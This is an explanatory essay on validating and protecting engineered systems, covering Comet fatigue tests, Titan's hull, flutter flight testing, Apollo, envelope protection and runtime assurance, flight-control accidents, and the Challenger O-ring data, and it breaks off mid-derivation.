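The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. De Havilland had pressurized a section of the fuselage to twice its working pressure. The company believed, as many experts did at the time, that a cabin that survived this undamaged would not fail from fatigue at the working pressure. In 1953 it checked this by pressurizing the same section repeatedly, and the section lasted about 18,000 cycles, far more than the company expected an aircraft to need. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, one after 1,290 pressurized flights and the other after about 900.

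The Royal Aircraft Establishment put another Comet, which had flown about 1,230 times, in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin. The cabin burst from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window after about 1,830 simulated flights, bringing the total to about 3,060. De Havilland's test section had lasted about six times as long.

The earlier overload explained much of the difference. Stress concentrates at the corners of windows, and at twice the working pressure the metal there had stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part. Each later pressurization had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull on the metal, so cracks started later and grew more slowly. De Havilland had unintentionally given its test section a protection against cracking that the aircraft in service lacked.

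Makers of pressure vessels deliberately overload them in this way, a process called autofrettage. The shuttle's Kevlar-wrapped vessels went through it as part of their proof test. Every vessel had the same treatment, so a test on one remained relevant to the others. If an overload is not part of normal production, it is safer to test strength and fatigue on separate articles, as Boeing did with the 777.

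### Titan

OceanGate, an American company, built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,840 metres down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the loss of Titan, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), records that the original aim was a depth rating of 6,000 metres, a safety factor of 2.25 and a life of 10,000 dives.

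The main part of the hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder five inches thick. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), an engineering firm calculated safety factors of 4.6 to 8.2 for the cylinder, but it used material strengths that OceanGate had supplied. The firm recommended testing thick samples to establish the actual strengths, and OceanGate replied that the tests would cost too much.

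Results from two one-third-scale models were much less encouraging. One imploded at about 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. Both had wrinkles in the carbon fibre. To avoid wrinkles in the full-size hull, the company built it in five layers, curing each one before bonding on the next with adhesive. That was a reasonable response to the failures, but the models were then no longer good evidence about the hull. OceanGate never made a model by the new method, and never tested a hull of that kind to failure.

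In early 2021 the finished hull underwent a proof test of five simulated dives in a pressure chamber in Maryland. The deepest was equivalent to 4,200 metres, or 1.09 times the depth of the wreck, and the operators held it there for 20 minutes. They could not test the hull at higher pressure because the titanium around the viewport might have deformed. According to the US Coast Guard, the industry standard for windows of unusual shape requires engineers to test five samples to destruction and a window to endure 1,000 cycles at full working pressure.

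Titan reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. Even if the hull had not been ageing and the dives had been independent trials, 13 successes would have shown only that reliability was at least 79 per cent per dive, at 95 per cent confidence. At the end of a dive in July 2022, people inside and nearby heard a loud bang. The chief executive told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The next two dives also reached the wreck.

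Sensors on the hull had recorded a change. When the NTSB plotted strain against depth, it found that parts of the hull responded differently near the surface after the bang, which suggested that some layers had separated. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. It also relied on an alarm that counted cracking sounds, but it had set the thresholds using hulls made by different methods, and the alarm did not go off.

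On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board. In the test chamber, it had survived the pressure found 850 metres deeper. The NTSB concluded that the separated layers had weakened the hull and that something had damaged it further after the summer of 2022, possibly a winter outdoors in freezing weather or a long tow through rough seas. In *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada considers it likely that damage built up with every dive. On either account, the hull was no longer as strong as it had been in the proof test.

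## Extending an envelope step by step

Boeing could test a wing's strength by breaking it on the ground. But flutter depends on the airflow at high speed, so the final check has to happen in flight, and a crew that reaches the flutter speed may lose the aircraft. Flight-test teams therefore use a build-up approach, in which they enlarge the validated region in small steps and use the measurements from each speed to decide whether the next one is safe.

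### Flutter and damping

A wing can vibrate by bending up and down or by twisting. In still air these two vibrations have different frequencies, and both die away. In flight, twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, which changes the lift, and the lift bends the wing. As speed rises, these forces often draw the two frequencies together. Once they nearly match, the lift can push the wing in the direction it is already moving on every swing, so the vibration takes energy from the airflow and grows. This is one kind of flutter. Other kinds involve control surfaces or the tail, and some home-built aircraft have fluttered at only 55 miles per hour, according to *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995).

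Damping is a measure of how quickly a vibration dies away. If one swing peaks at x₁ and the next swing in the same direction peaks at x₂, the damping is

g = ln(x₁ / x₂) / π

A wingtip that swings 10 millimetres and then 8.3 has a damping of about 0.06. At zero damping the vibration stays the same size, and at negative damping it grows. Flutter begins where the damping of any one vibration reaches zero.

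### The test cycle

In the early years of aviation, pilots checked for flutter by flying to maximum speed to see whether it occurred. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe introduced a more careful method, which was to shake the aircraft at its natural frequencies while flying at gradually increasing speeds, and plot the size of the response, which should rise steeply as flutter approaches. German engineers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test. Kehoe reports that the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the aircraft and for recording its response.

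Modern tests follow the same idea. Engineers first build a mathematical model of the aircraft and correct it with measurements taken while shaking the real one on the ground. If they have cleared the aircraft to 360 knots and want to reach 380, they predict the damping at 380, and the pilot accelerates to that speed and holds it. The crew makes the structure vibrate, perhaps with a sharp tap on the controls or with small oscillating vanes on the wingtips. Engineers on the ground calculate the damping from the sensor signals and compare it with their prediction. If the two match, the engineers predict the damping at the next speed and clear the pilot to go there. If not, the pilot slows down while the engineers look for the reason.

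Extending an envelope step by step takes many repetitions. The F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps of the shaking equipment to clear its basic envelope. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) gives steps of only 5 to 10 kilometres per hour for light aircraft close to their maximum permitted speed.

A flight test that produces no flutter is reassuring only if the crew has excited the vibration that could lead to it. In one test in the 1950s, pulses of the rudder produced no flutter, but small rockets on the structure set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 passed its flutter tests, but its rudder and tail boom later shook violently in rough air, which excited the structure harder than the test crew had.

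Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test speed to the next the most dangerous part of the cycle. In the practice he describes, engineers analysed damping only at the steady test points. Between those points, they watched the raw sensor traces and relied on experience.

### Two aircraft with the same damping

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, both have a design dive speed of 400 knots, and engineers measure the damping of each at four speeds. The table also gives the frequencies of B's bending and twisting vibrations.

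| Airspeed (knots) | A: damping | B: damping | B: bending (Hz) | B: twisting (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3.28 | 4.82 |
| 360 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 3.36 | 4.77 |
| 380 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.69 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3.60 | 4.58 |

Aircraft A loses 0.01 of damping every 20 knots. If that continues, it will lose its remaining 0.06 over the next 120 knots, and flutter will begin at 520 knots. Comparing each reading with the prediction protects the crew if the trend changes. If the reading at 380 knots had been 0.055 instead of the predicted 0.07, a line through the last two points would have reached zero at 424 knots, and the team would have had good reason to stop.

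The estimate of 520 knots is imprecise. If the damping readings at 380 and 400 knots could each be wrong by up to 0.003, a line through those two points could reach zero anywhere between 471 and 715 knots. Using more points helps, and so does exciting the structure strongly, because weak excitation makes the damping readings scatter more.

Some real aircraft have behaved like A. When the US Air Force tested a KC-135 with winglets, two vibrations at 2.6 and 3.0 hertz began to couple as speed rose. Their damping fell gradually, and the team stopped when continuing was no longer safe. An F-16 carrying a particular set of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks allowed a better check on the extrapolation, because its vibration grew only to a limited size, so pilots could safely fly to the point of zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings had predicted that point closely.

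Aircraft B appears safer than A, since its damping has not fallen at all. A trend line through the readings is flat and never reaches zero. But B's two frequencies are converging, and a simple model of how bending and twisting interact shows why that matters. When both vibrations have the same small damping, a quantity called the flutter margin is approximately

F = [(f₂² − f₁²) / 2]²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frequencies. Flutter begins close to the speed at which F reaches zero. For B, F falls from about 39 at 340 knots to 16 at 400. The model also gives the shape of the curve to extrapolate, which is a quadratic in dynamic pressure (a quantity proportional to air density and the square of airspeed). That curve reaches zero at about 430 knots.

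In this model, B's damping would still be 0.06 at 430 knots but would fall to zero at about 432. At 435, the vibration would double in size about every 1.3 seconds. Lind and Brenner (1999), in *On-Line Analysis during a Flight Test*, call such a sudden loss of stability "explosive flutter". Kehoe doubted that the methods of 1995 could predict it in time.

The flutter margin also has limits, because its simple form assumes a particular kind of flutter. NASA tested several prediction methods in April 2001 by flying a small wing until it fluttered and broke. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, reports that the wing's damping trended clearly towards instability, but its frequencies began to converge only very close to flutter, so a team watching only the frequencies would have had little warning. Between Mach 0.50 and 0.70, the equipment also failed to excite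 the bending vibration consistently, which made the vibration's damping hard to measure.

Lind compared four methods that extrapolate from flight measurements, including damping trends and the flutter margin, with the flutterometer, which also uses a model of the specific structure. At each test point, the flutterometer widens the uncertainty in the model until the range of predicted responses includes the measured one. It then calculates the highest speed at which every version of the model within that uncertainty remains stable.

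The four extrapolation methods gave poor predictions from low-speed data but became more accurate as the wing neared flutter. The flutterometer's estimate was cautious, staying below the true flutter speed throughout the test. A summary in Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine, therefore recommends relying on the flutterometer early in a test and on the measured trends later. That seems sensible for a wing like this one, whose damping gave a warning. But with an aircraft like B, a team that switched to the damping trend near 430 knots would give up the better guide when it needed it most.

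### The 15 per cent margin

Section 25.629 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, legally requires the 15 per cent flutter margin beyond design dive speed for large aeroplanes in the United States. The margin applies to equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would give the same dynamic pressure. For A and B, it extends to 460 knots. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so a 15 per cent margin in speed is a margin of about 32 per cent in force. If the design dive speed is below Mach 1, the manufacturer may limit the enlarged envelope to Mach 1.

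The flight tests must show a proper margin of damping and "no large and rapid reduction in damping" as the aircraft approaches its demonstrated dive speed. Aircraft B could pass these tests because its damping is steady up to 400 knots. But it flutters at 432 knots, which only the analysis would reveal, so it would still fail the requirement as a whole.

The analysis often leaves out the structure's own damping, which engineers commonly assume to be 0.03. Under one method in the FAA guidance, no important vibration may grow at any speed up to the dive speed, even without this damping. Between the dive speed and 1.15 times that speed, the airflow may feed energy into a vibration, but no more than the assumed damping of 0.03 could absorb.

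The margin used to be larger. US rules in the 1940s set a factor of 1.2 on speed, and Garcia notes that Europe reduced its factor for large aeroplanes from 1.2 to 1.15 in 2005. Light aircraft in Europe generally still have to meet 1.2. An FAA amendment (2024) clarified that manufacturers must consider every condition in the manoeuvring envelope and moved some combinations of system failures into the section, but left the 15 per cent margin unchanged.

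### What the method depends on

Extending an envelope step by step requires small steps, a warning that engineers can measure before failure, a way to return to safe conditions, and a model that predicts what the next step will do. The faster the warning develops, the smaller the steps must be. At 400 knots, a 20-knot step removes one-sixth of aircraft A's remaining damping. For aircraft B, a step of only 5 kilometres per hour (2.7 knots) could take it from a damping of 0.06 to flutter. Smaller steps would not help B's crew much unless they also watched the frequencies. Some dangerous thresholds may give no measurable warning.

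The warning also has to reach someone who will act on it, which did not happen with the strain data from Titan's hull.

The usual way to stop flutter is to slow down, which works only if the aircraft can slow faster than the vibration grows. If engineers can't guarantee that, they can design the test so that losing the structure being tested is acceptable. In *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*, Lind, Voracek and colleagues explain that flying a piloted aircraft to flutter would have been too dangerous, and an unpiloted one too expensive. They instead mounted an 18-inch wing under an F-15. They built the wing from foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre, with no large metal parts that could damage the fighter when the wing broke.

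Engineers need to make the prediction before the flight. After seeing a surprising measurement, they can usually adjust a model to fit it, and the improved fit may hide that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

Even careful step-by-step testing clears an aircraft only in the condition in which it was tested. Garcia lists worn joints, loose balance weights and thick paint on control surfaces among the causes of flutter in light aircraft. Repainting an aileron can change its balance enough to make a previously safe speed dangerous.

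### Apollo 7 to Apollo 10

NASA applied similar reasoning to whole missions before it tried to land on the Moon. In October 1968 the crew of Apollo 7 spent 11 days in Earth orbit testing the command and service module, the spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the Moon and back. Apollo 8 took the same type of spacecraft into orbit around the Moon that December. In March 1969 the crew of Apollo 9 tested the lunar module, the landing craft, in Earth orbit, where two of them flew it away from the command module and then docked again. In May, Apollo 10 took both craft to the Moon, and two astronauts flew the lunar module down to about 15 kilometres above the surface before climbing back. That left the final descent, the landing, the time on the surface and the take-off for Apollo 11 in July.

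Some steps were large. NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit before sending anyone to the Moon, but the module was late, so it sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without one. The mission was also the first to carry a crew on the Saturn V rocket, which had suffered engine failures and severe vibration on its previous flight. On the way out, the spacecraft followed a path that would have taken it around the Moon and back to Earth without a major engine firing, and the crew fired the main engine briefly to check it. Once they were in lunar orbit, they could get home only if that engine worked again, and they had no lunar module whose engine could serve as a backup.

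One success at each stage was weak evidence of reliability, just as 13 successful dives were for Titan. The missions were more useful for checking predictions and finding mistakes. Tracking Apollo 10 helped NASA refine its model of the Moon's uneven gravity, which pulls spacecraft off their expected paths. The flight also exposed a problem with the crew's procedures. As the astronauts prepared to separate the lunar module's upper and lower parts, a wrongly set switch sent the craft into a violent tumble. They regained control within seconds, about 15 kilometres above the surface.

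## Automatic protection that keeps a vehicle inside its limits

Flight tests establish an aircraft's safe limits, but a startled pilot can exceed them within seconds. Many modern aircraft therefore have envelope protection, automatic control that keeps them within those limits. It became common on airliners with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to signals from the pilot's stick.

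### How envelope protection works

Suppose the example aircraft from the V-n diagram is flying at 200 knots when the pilot sees a hill ahead and pulls the stick fully back. The wing can produce 4 g at that speed, but the limit is 2.5 g. Sensors measure the load factor, the airspeed and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Computers use a rule to predict from these measurements whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit. If the load factor is 2.2 g and rising by 1 g per second, and the control surfaces take 0.3 seconds to respond, the computers have to act immediately because the load factor will reach 2.5 g by the time the surfaces respond. A limiter reduces the movement of the control surfaces, and the aircraft settles at 2.5 g with the stick still fully back.

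These protections depend on sensors, so airliners carry several of each. If three sensors report angles of attack of 5.0, 5.2 and 50 degrees, the computers can take the middle value and ignore the outlier. If only two sensors are left and they report 5 and 50, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which. If they acted on the 50 and it was wrong, they would push the nose down for no reason. Airbus aircraft respond to such a disagreement by switching from "normal law" to a fallback mode called "alternate law", in which the pilot still has control but most of the protections are gone.

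### Hard limits and limits the pilot can override

Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft have hard limits. In normal law the pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 g, stall the wing or bank beyond 67 degrees, which is roughly the bank at which a level turn needs 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 and 787 instead make the controls harder to move near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can still exceed it. If the pilot banks a 777 beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, and near a stall the control column becomes harder to pull.

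The argument for an override is that limit load is well below the load that breaks the aircraft. If the example aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 knots, it loses about 92 metres of height pulling out at 2.5 g and about 56 metres at 3.5 g, which is still below the ultimate load factor of 3.75. A pilot about to hit the ground would accept bent wings to save those 36 metres. The China Airlines 747 that recovered from its fall in 1985 far exceeded its limit load.

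The argument for a hard limit is that a frightened pilot who pulls as hard as possible without one may break the wing. With the limit, the pilot can pull fully back at once and get 2.5 g without having to feel for the right amount.

According to Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, envelope protection has cut loss-of-control incidents by 90 per cent compared with the previous generation of airliners. The effect is large even allowing for other improvements between the generations. But the newer generation includes the 777 and 787, so the figure supports envelope protection in general and is little help in judging which kind is better. That depends mainly on whether pilots misjudge a limit more often than they have a good reason to exceed it, and on how often the computers are wrong.

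### Runtime assurance

The same idea works when the pilot is a computer program. In runtime assurance, a complex controller flies the vehicle while a simpler monitor checks what it is about to do. If the vehicle is close to a boundary, the monitor hands control to a backup or changes the command. The main advantage, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that engineers can verify the monitor and backup without verifying the complex controller to the same standard. They can then update the complex controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and they warn that the guarantee fails if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model on which the guarantee is based.

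The monitor has to intervene while recovery is still possible. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so if it is 50 metres from a wall at that speed, it can no longer stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits indefinitely, and it depends on how hard the vehicle can brake as well as where the wall is. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation and intervene when the manoeuvre barely succeeds.

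The backup also has to end somewhere safe. A car can stop, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, so its backup might be to fly in a circle until someone decides what to do next.

In the common version, called the Simplex architecture, engineers verify the backup controller before using it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification, so even the backup can be a controller that is hard to verify, such as a neural network. In the paper's simulated groups of F-16s, the checks prevented every collision, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

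### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

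Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, it starts the recovery "at the last instant". The delay is deliberate because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, and the pilot can cancel a recovery.

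Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98 per cent is a projection, but the saves are unusually direct evidence, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without the system.

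### The control-barrier condition

Auto GCAS waits and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention that grows as the boundary gets closer. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and require

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where a is a positive constant. The vehicle may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly as h gets smaller. At the fastest approach the condition allows, h shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version of this result. If an error in the model pushes the vehicle outside, h is negative, so the condition requires h to increase and the vehicle heads back. A filter can enforce the condition by choosing the permitted command closest to the one that the pilot or main controller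 requested.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a floor, and h is its height above that floor in feet. If a is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, and at 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. A pilot descending at a steady 80 feet per second notices nothing until h falls to 800. The filter then begins to slow the descent. A larger a delays the intervention but makes it more violent:

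| a (per second) | Height above floor when the filter intervenes | Approximate load factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 feet | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 160 feet | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 80 feet | 3.5 |

The last row is impossible for an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g. Doubling the descent rate would double the deceleration needed, so even a = 0.5 would then require about 3.5 g. The proof by Ames and colleagues assumes that the vehicle can always carry out some command that satisfies the condition. For that to be true here, h would have to depend on the descent rate as well as the height, just as the car's safe set depends on its speed.

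### When the sensors are wrong

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating Qantas Flight 72 pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had been sending brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight-control computers were supposed to ignore such spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike arrived just as the hold ended, and the computers accepted it and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. At first the captain's pull on the stick seemed to have no effect. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports the Australian investigators' finding that a design limitation in the software had combined with the faulty unit. Airbus later redesigned the software.

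Voting among sensors gives less protection if the same cause affects several of them. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 got stuck during a climb and outvoted the healthy one. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later switched off some air-data units to force the aircraft into alternate law. The US Department of Transportation had already published a rule requiring A320-family operators to install software better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once.

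The Boeing 737 MAX had a Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down at high angles of attack. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle acceptably near a stall. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed. That crash and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people.

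The MAX crews had an override, a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the tailplane's motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew did not work out what was happening in time. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was so fast and so far out of trim that they could not move the tailplane back by hand. An override therefore helps only if the crew can recognize the problem before it gets too large. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

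### When protection disappears

Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law, which lacks the stall protection of normal law. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the wing stalled, which the computers would have prevented in normal law. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

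The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The stall warning added to the confusion. Below 60 knots of measured airspeed, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

Switching to alternate law was reasonable, given what can happen when computers act on bad data. But it left the pilots without protection when they were already confused and unused to flying by hand at that height. Airbus has since developed a limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes the limit as a way to delay a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back. It reports that 20 per cent of A320s are equipped with the limit, but none of the A330s, the type that crashed.

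### A hazard the limiter did not cover

American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York on 12 November 2001 and flew into the turbulent wake of a 747. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other several times within seconds. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The A300 had a device that reduced the rudder's range as speed increased, and it was working. It limited each movement to about 9 degrees but did not prevent reversals. Each time the aircraft swung to one side, the first officer reversed the rudder, and the force from the sideways airflow added to the force from the rudder itself. The fin failed at about twice its limit load, above the required 1.5 times. Certification rules had required manufacturers to consider a full rudder movement and its release, but not a series of reversals.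 Many pilots also believed that no control movement could break the aircraft below the manoeuvring speed.

### A fault in the computer itself

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the software design of the two elevator and aileron computers as a possible factor. These computers turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second computer as the cause. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator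 BEA, the event occurred at a probable switchover between the two.

Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely, since no burst of solar particles was under way that day.

Aircraft systems are meant to prevent such errors from moving the aircraft. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that several channels normally do the same calculation, so that healthy channels can outvote a corrupted one. Software can also keep three copies of important data and repair the one that differs. Daniels guesses that the new software, L104, had added a function without either safeguard. The NTSB was still investigating when he wrote in May 2026.

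Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) offered L104 as a way to keep envelope protection available more often. The update was meant to reduce losses of protection like the one on Air France 447, but it appears to have introduced a new danger. Computers with enough authority to keep an aircraft inside its envelope can also push it outside. In the worst case, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the fault could move the elevators enough to exceed the aircraft's structural capability.

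On 28 November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to replace L104 before the next passenger flight, in most cases by going back to the previous version. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported three days later that fewer than 100 still needed the change. Airlines could act that quickly because they had an earlier version with a long service record.

### Measured variables and known boundaries

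Every protection system described here needs a measured quantity and a known boundary. Air France 447 lost its airspeed measurement. On American 587, the rudder limiter had no boundary for repeated reversals. Auto GCAS has an excellent record, but it cannot avoid a hill that is missing from its map.

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, similarly argues that, for automated systems in general, designers can prove an envelope is safe only if they fully know how the system behaves. One of his examples is a rule that keeps a self-driving car far enough behind the next car to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. The rule works because braking follows known physics.

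Where designers lack that knowledge, they can use a cruder safeguard, such as the circuit breakers that limit price movements on financial markets. A circuit breaker works without a theory of why prices are falling, but for that reason it gives much weaker assurance. Stopping is also a poor response for a system that is safe only while it is running, such as an aircraft in flight. Monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs to learned models are similarly meant to catch conditions that nobody listed in advance.

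## Predicting O-ring behaviour at 31°F from warmer flights

In January 1986 nobody knew how cold the space shuttle's booster joints could get before they leaked. Challenger launched on 28 January, in colder weather than any shuttle before it, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission concluded that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster after its rubber seals failed. The evening before the launch, engineers had tried to predict how those seals would behave at the forecast temperature of about 31°F, using evidence from 23 warmer flights and some bench tests.

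### How the joint sealed

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters had four steel motor segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The three joints between the segments were called field joints, and the shuttle had six in all. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped slot in the rim of the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, lay in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. The one nearer the fuel was the primary seal and the other was a backup. Putty filled the space between the primary O-ring and the burning fuel.

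When the booster ignited, the pressure inside made its walls bulge. The joints were stiffer than the walls, so they bent slightly and the tang moved away from the O-rings. At the primary O-ring of the joint that failed, this movement could widen the gap by about 0.029 inches over the first 600 milliseconds after ignition. Assembly had squeezed the O-ring by roughly 0.04 inches, so warm rubber could spring back and follow the tang at least part of the way.

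The designers also expected gas pressure to help seal the joint. According to the Presidential Commission, the pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring into the gap. This had to happen early, because if the gap had already opened too far, hot gas could rush past the O-ring (engineers called this "blow-by") and burn it away. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, writes in *Telecon Meeting* that he and his colleagues thought the backup seal was very likely to work during the first 170 milliseconds, less likely up to 330, and unlikely after that.

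Cold slowed the seal by hardening the rubber, making it spring back more slowly, and thickening the grease around it. If the joint squeezed an O-ring so tightly that it filled its groove, gas could not get behind it to push it into the gap. A warm O-ring would regain its shape as the gap opened and let gas in behind it, but a cold one might stay flattened too long to seal the joint in time.

### Damaged and undamaged flights

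The shuttle had flown 24 times before, and engineers had inspected the boosters from 23 of those flights (the other pair sank). On seven of the 23, at least one of the six primary O-rings in the field joints showed what the Presidential Commission called thermal distress, meaning erosion, blow-by or excessive heating.

| Flights | Temperature at launch (°F) |
|---|---|
| With damage | 53 (two O-rings), 57, 58, 63, 70, 70, 75 (two O-rings) |
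| Without damage | 66, 67, 67, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76, 76, 78, 79, 81 |

A plot of only the seven damaged flights shows no sign that cold matters. The two with the most damaged O-rings were the coldest and the warmest, at 53°F and 75°F. *The Challenger disaster*, a chapter of an online statistics course, fits a straight line to these seven points and gets a flat one. When it adds the 16 undamaged flights, the line slopes clearly downwards as temperature rises. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it.

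Leaving out the undamaged flights removes the evidence about how often damage happens. The damaged flights alone can show only whether damage, when it occurs, is more extensive in the cold. If temperature did not affect whether a flight had damage, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody would have chosen to test the four coldest flights without first looking at the data.

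Accounts differ on whether anyone used the misleading plot that evening. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 statistical paper by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who write that the plot played an important role in the discussion. But Simonoff's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999) says two Thiokol employees produced an equivalent table afterwards to illustrate the reasoning, and Boisjoly's description of the 14 charts includes no such plot. Cherry also asks how people would have read the plot if the 75°F flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two. The points would then have suggested that cold made the damage worse.

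The flights differed in test pressure as well as temperature. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two O-rings, and over the years they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure was more likely to blow holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the O-ring through them. Field joints had problems on 14 per cent of flights checked at 50 pounds and 56 per cent of those checked at 200. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fitted temperature and pressure together and found a clear effect of temperature on erosion but no clear effect of pressure. But with so few flights, its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large pressure effect.

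### Fitting a curve

To go from "more often in the cold" to a number for 31°F, a statistician needs a formula that relates temperature to the chance of damage. The usual choice is a logistic model. If p is the probability that one O-ring suffers damage, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the model assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount for every degree:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·T

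Any choice of a and b gives a value of p for each flight, and therefore a probability for what the engineers found after it. If the six O-rings are independent, the probability of finding exactly k of them damaged is

[6! / (k! (6 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ

Multiplying the results for all 23 flights gives the probability of the whole record. A computer then searches for the a and b that make this probability as large as possible. Simonoff obtains a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156.

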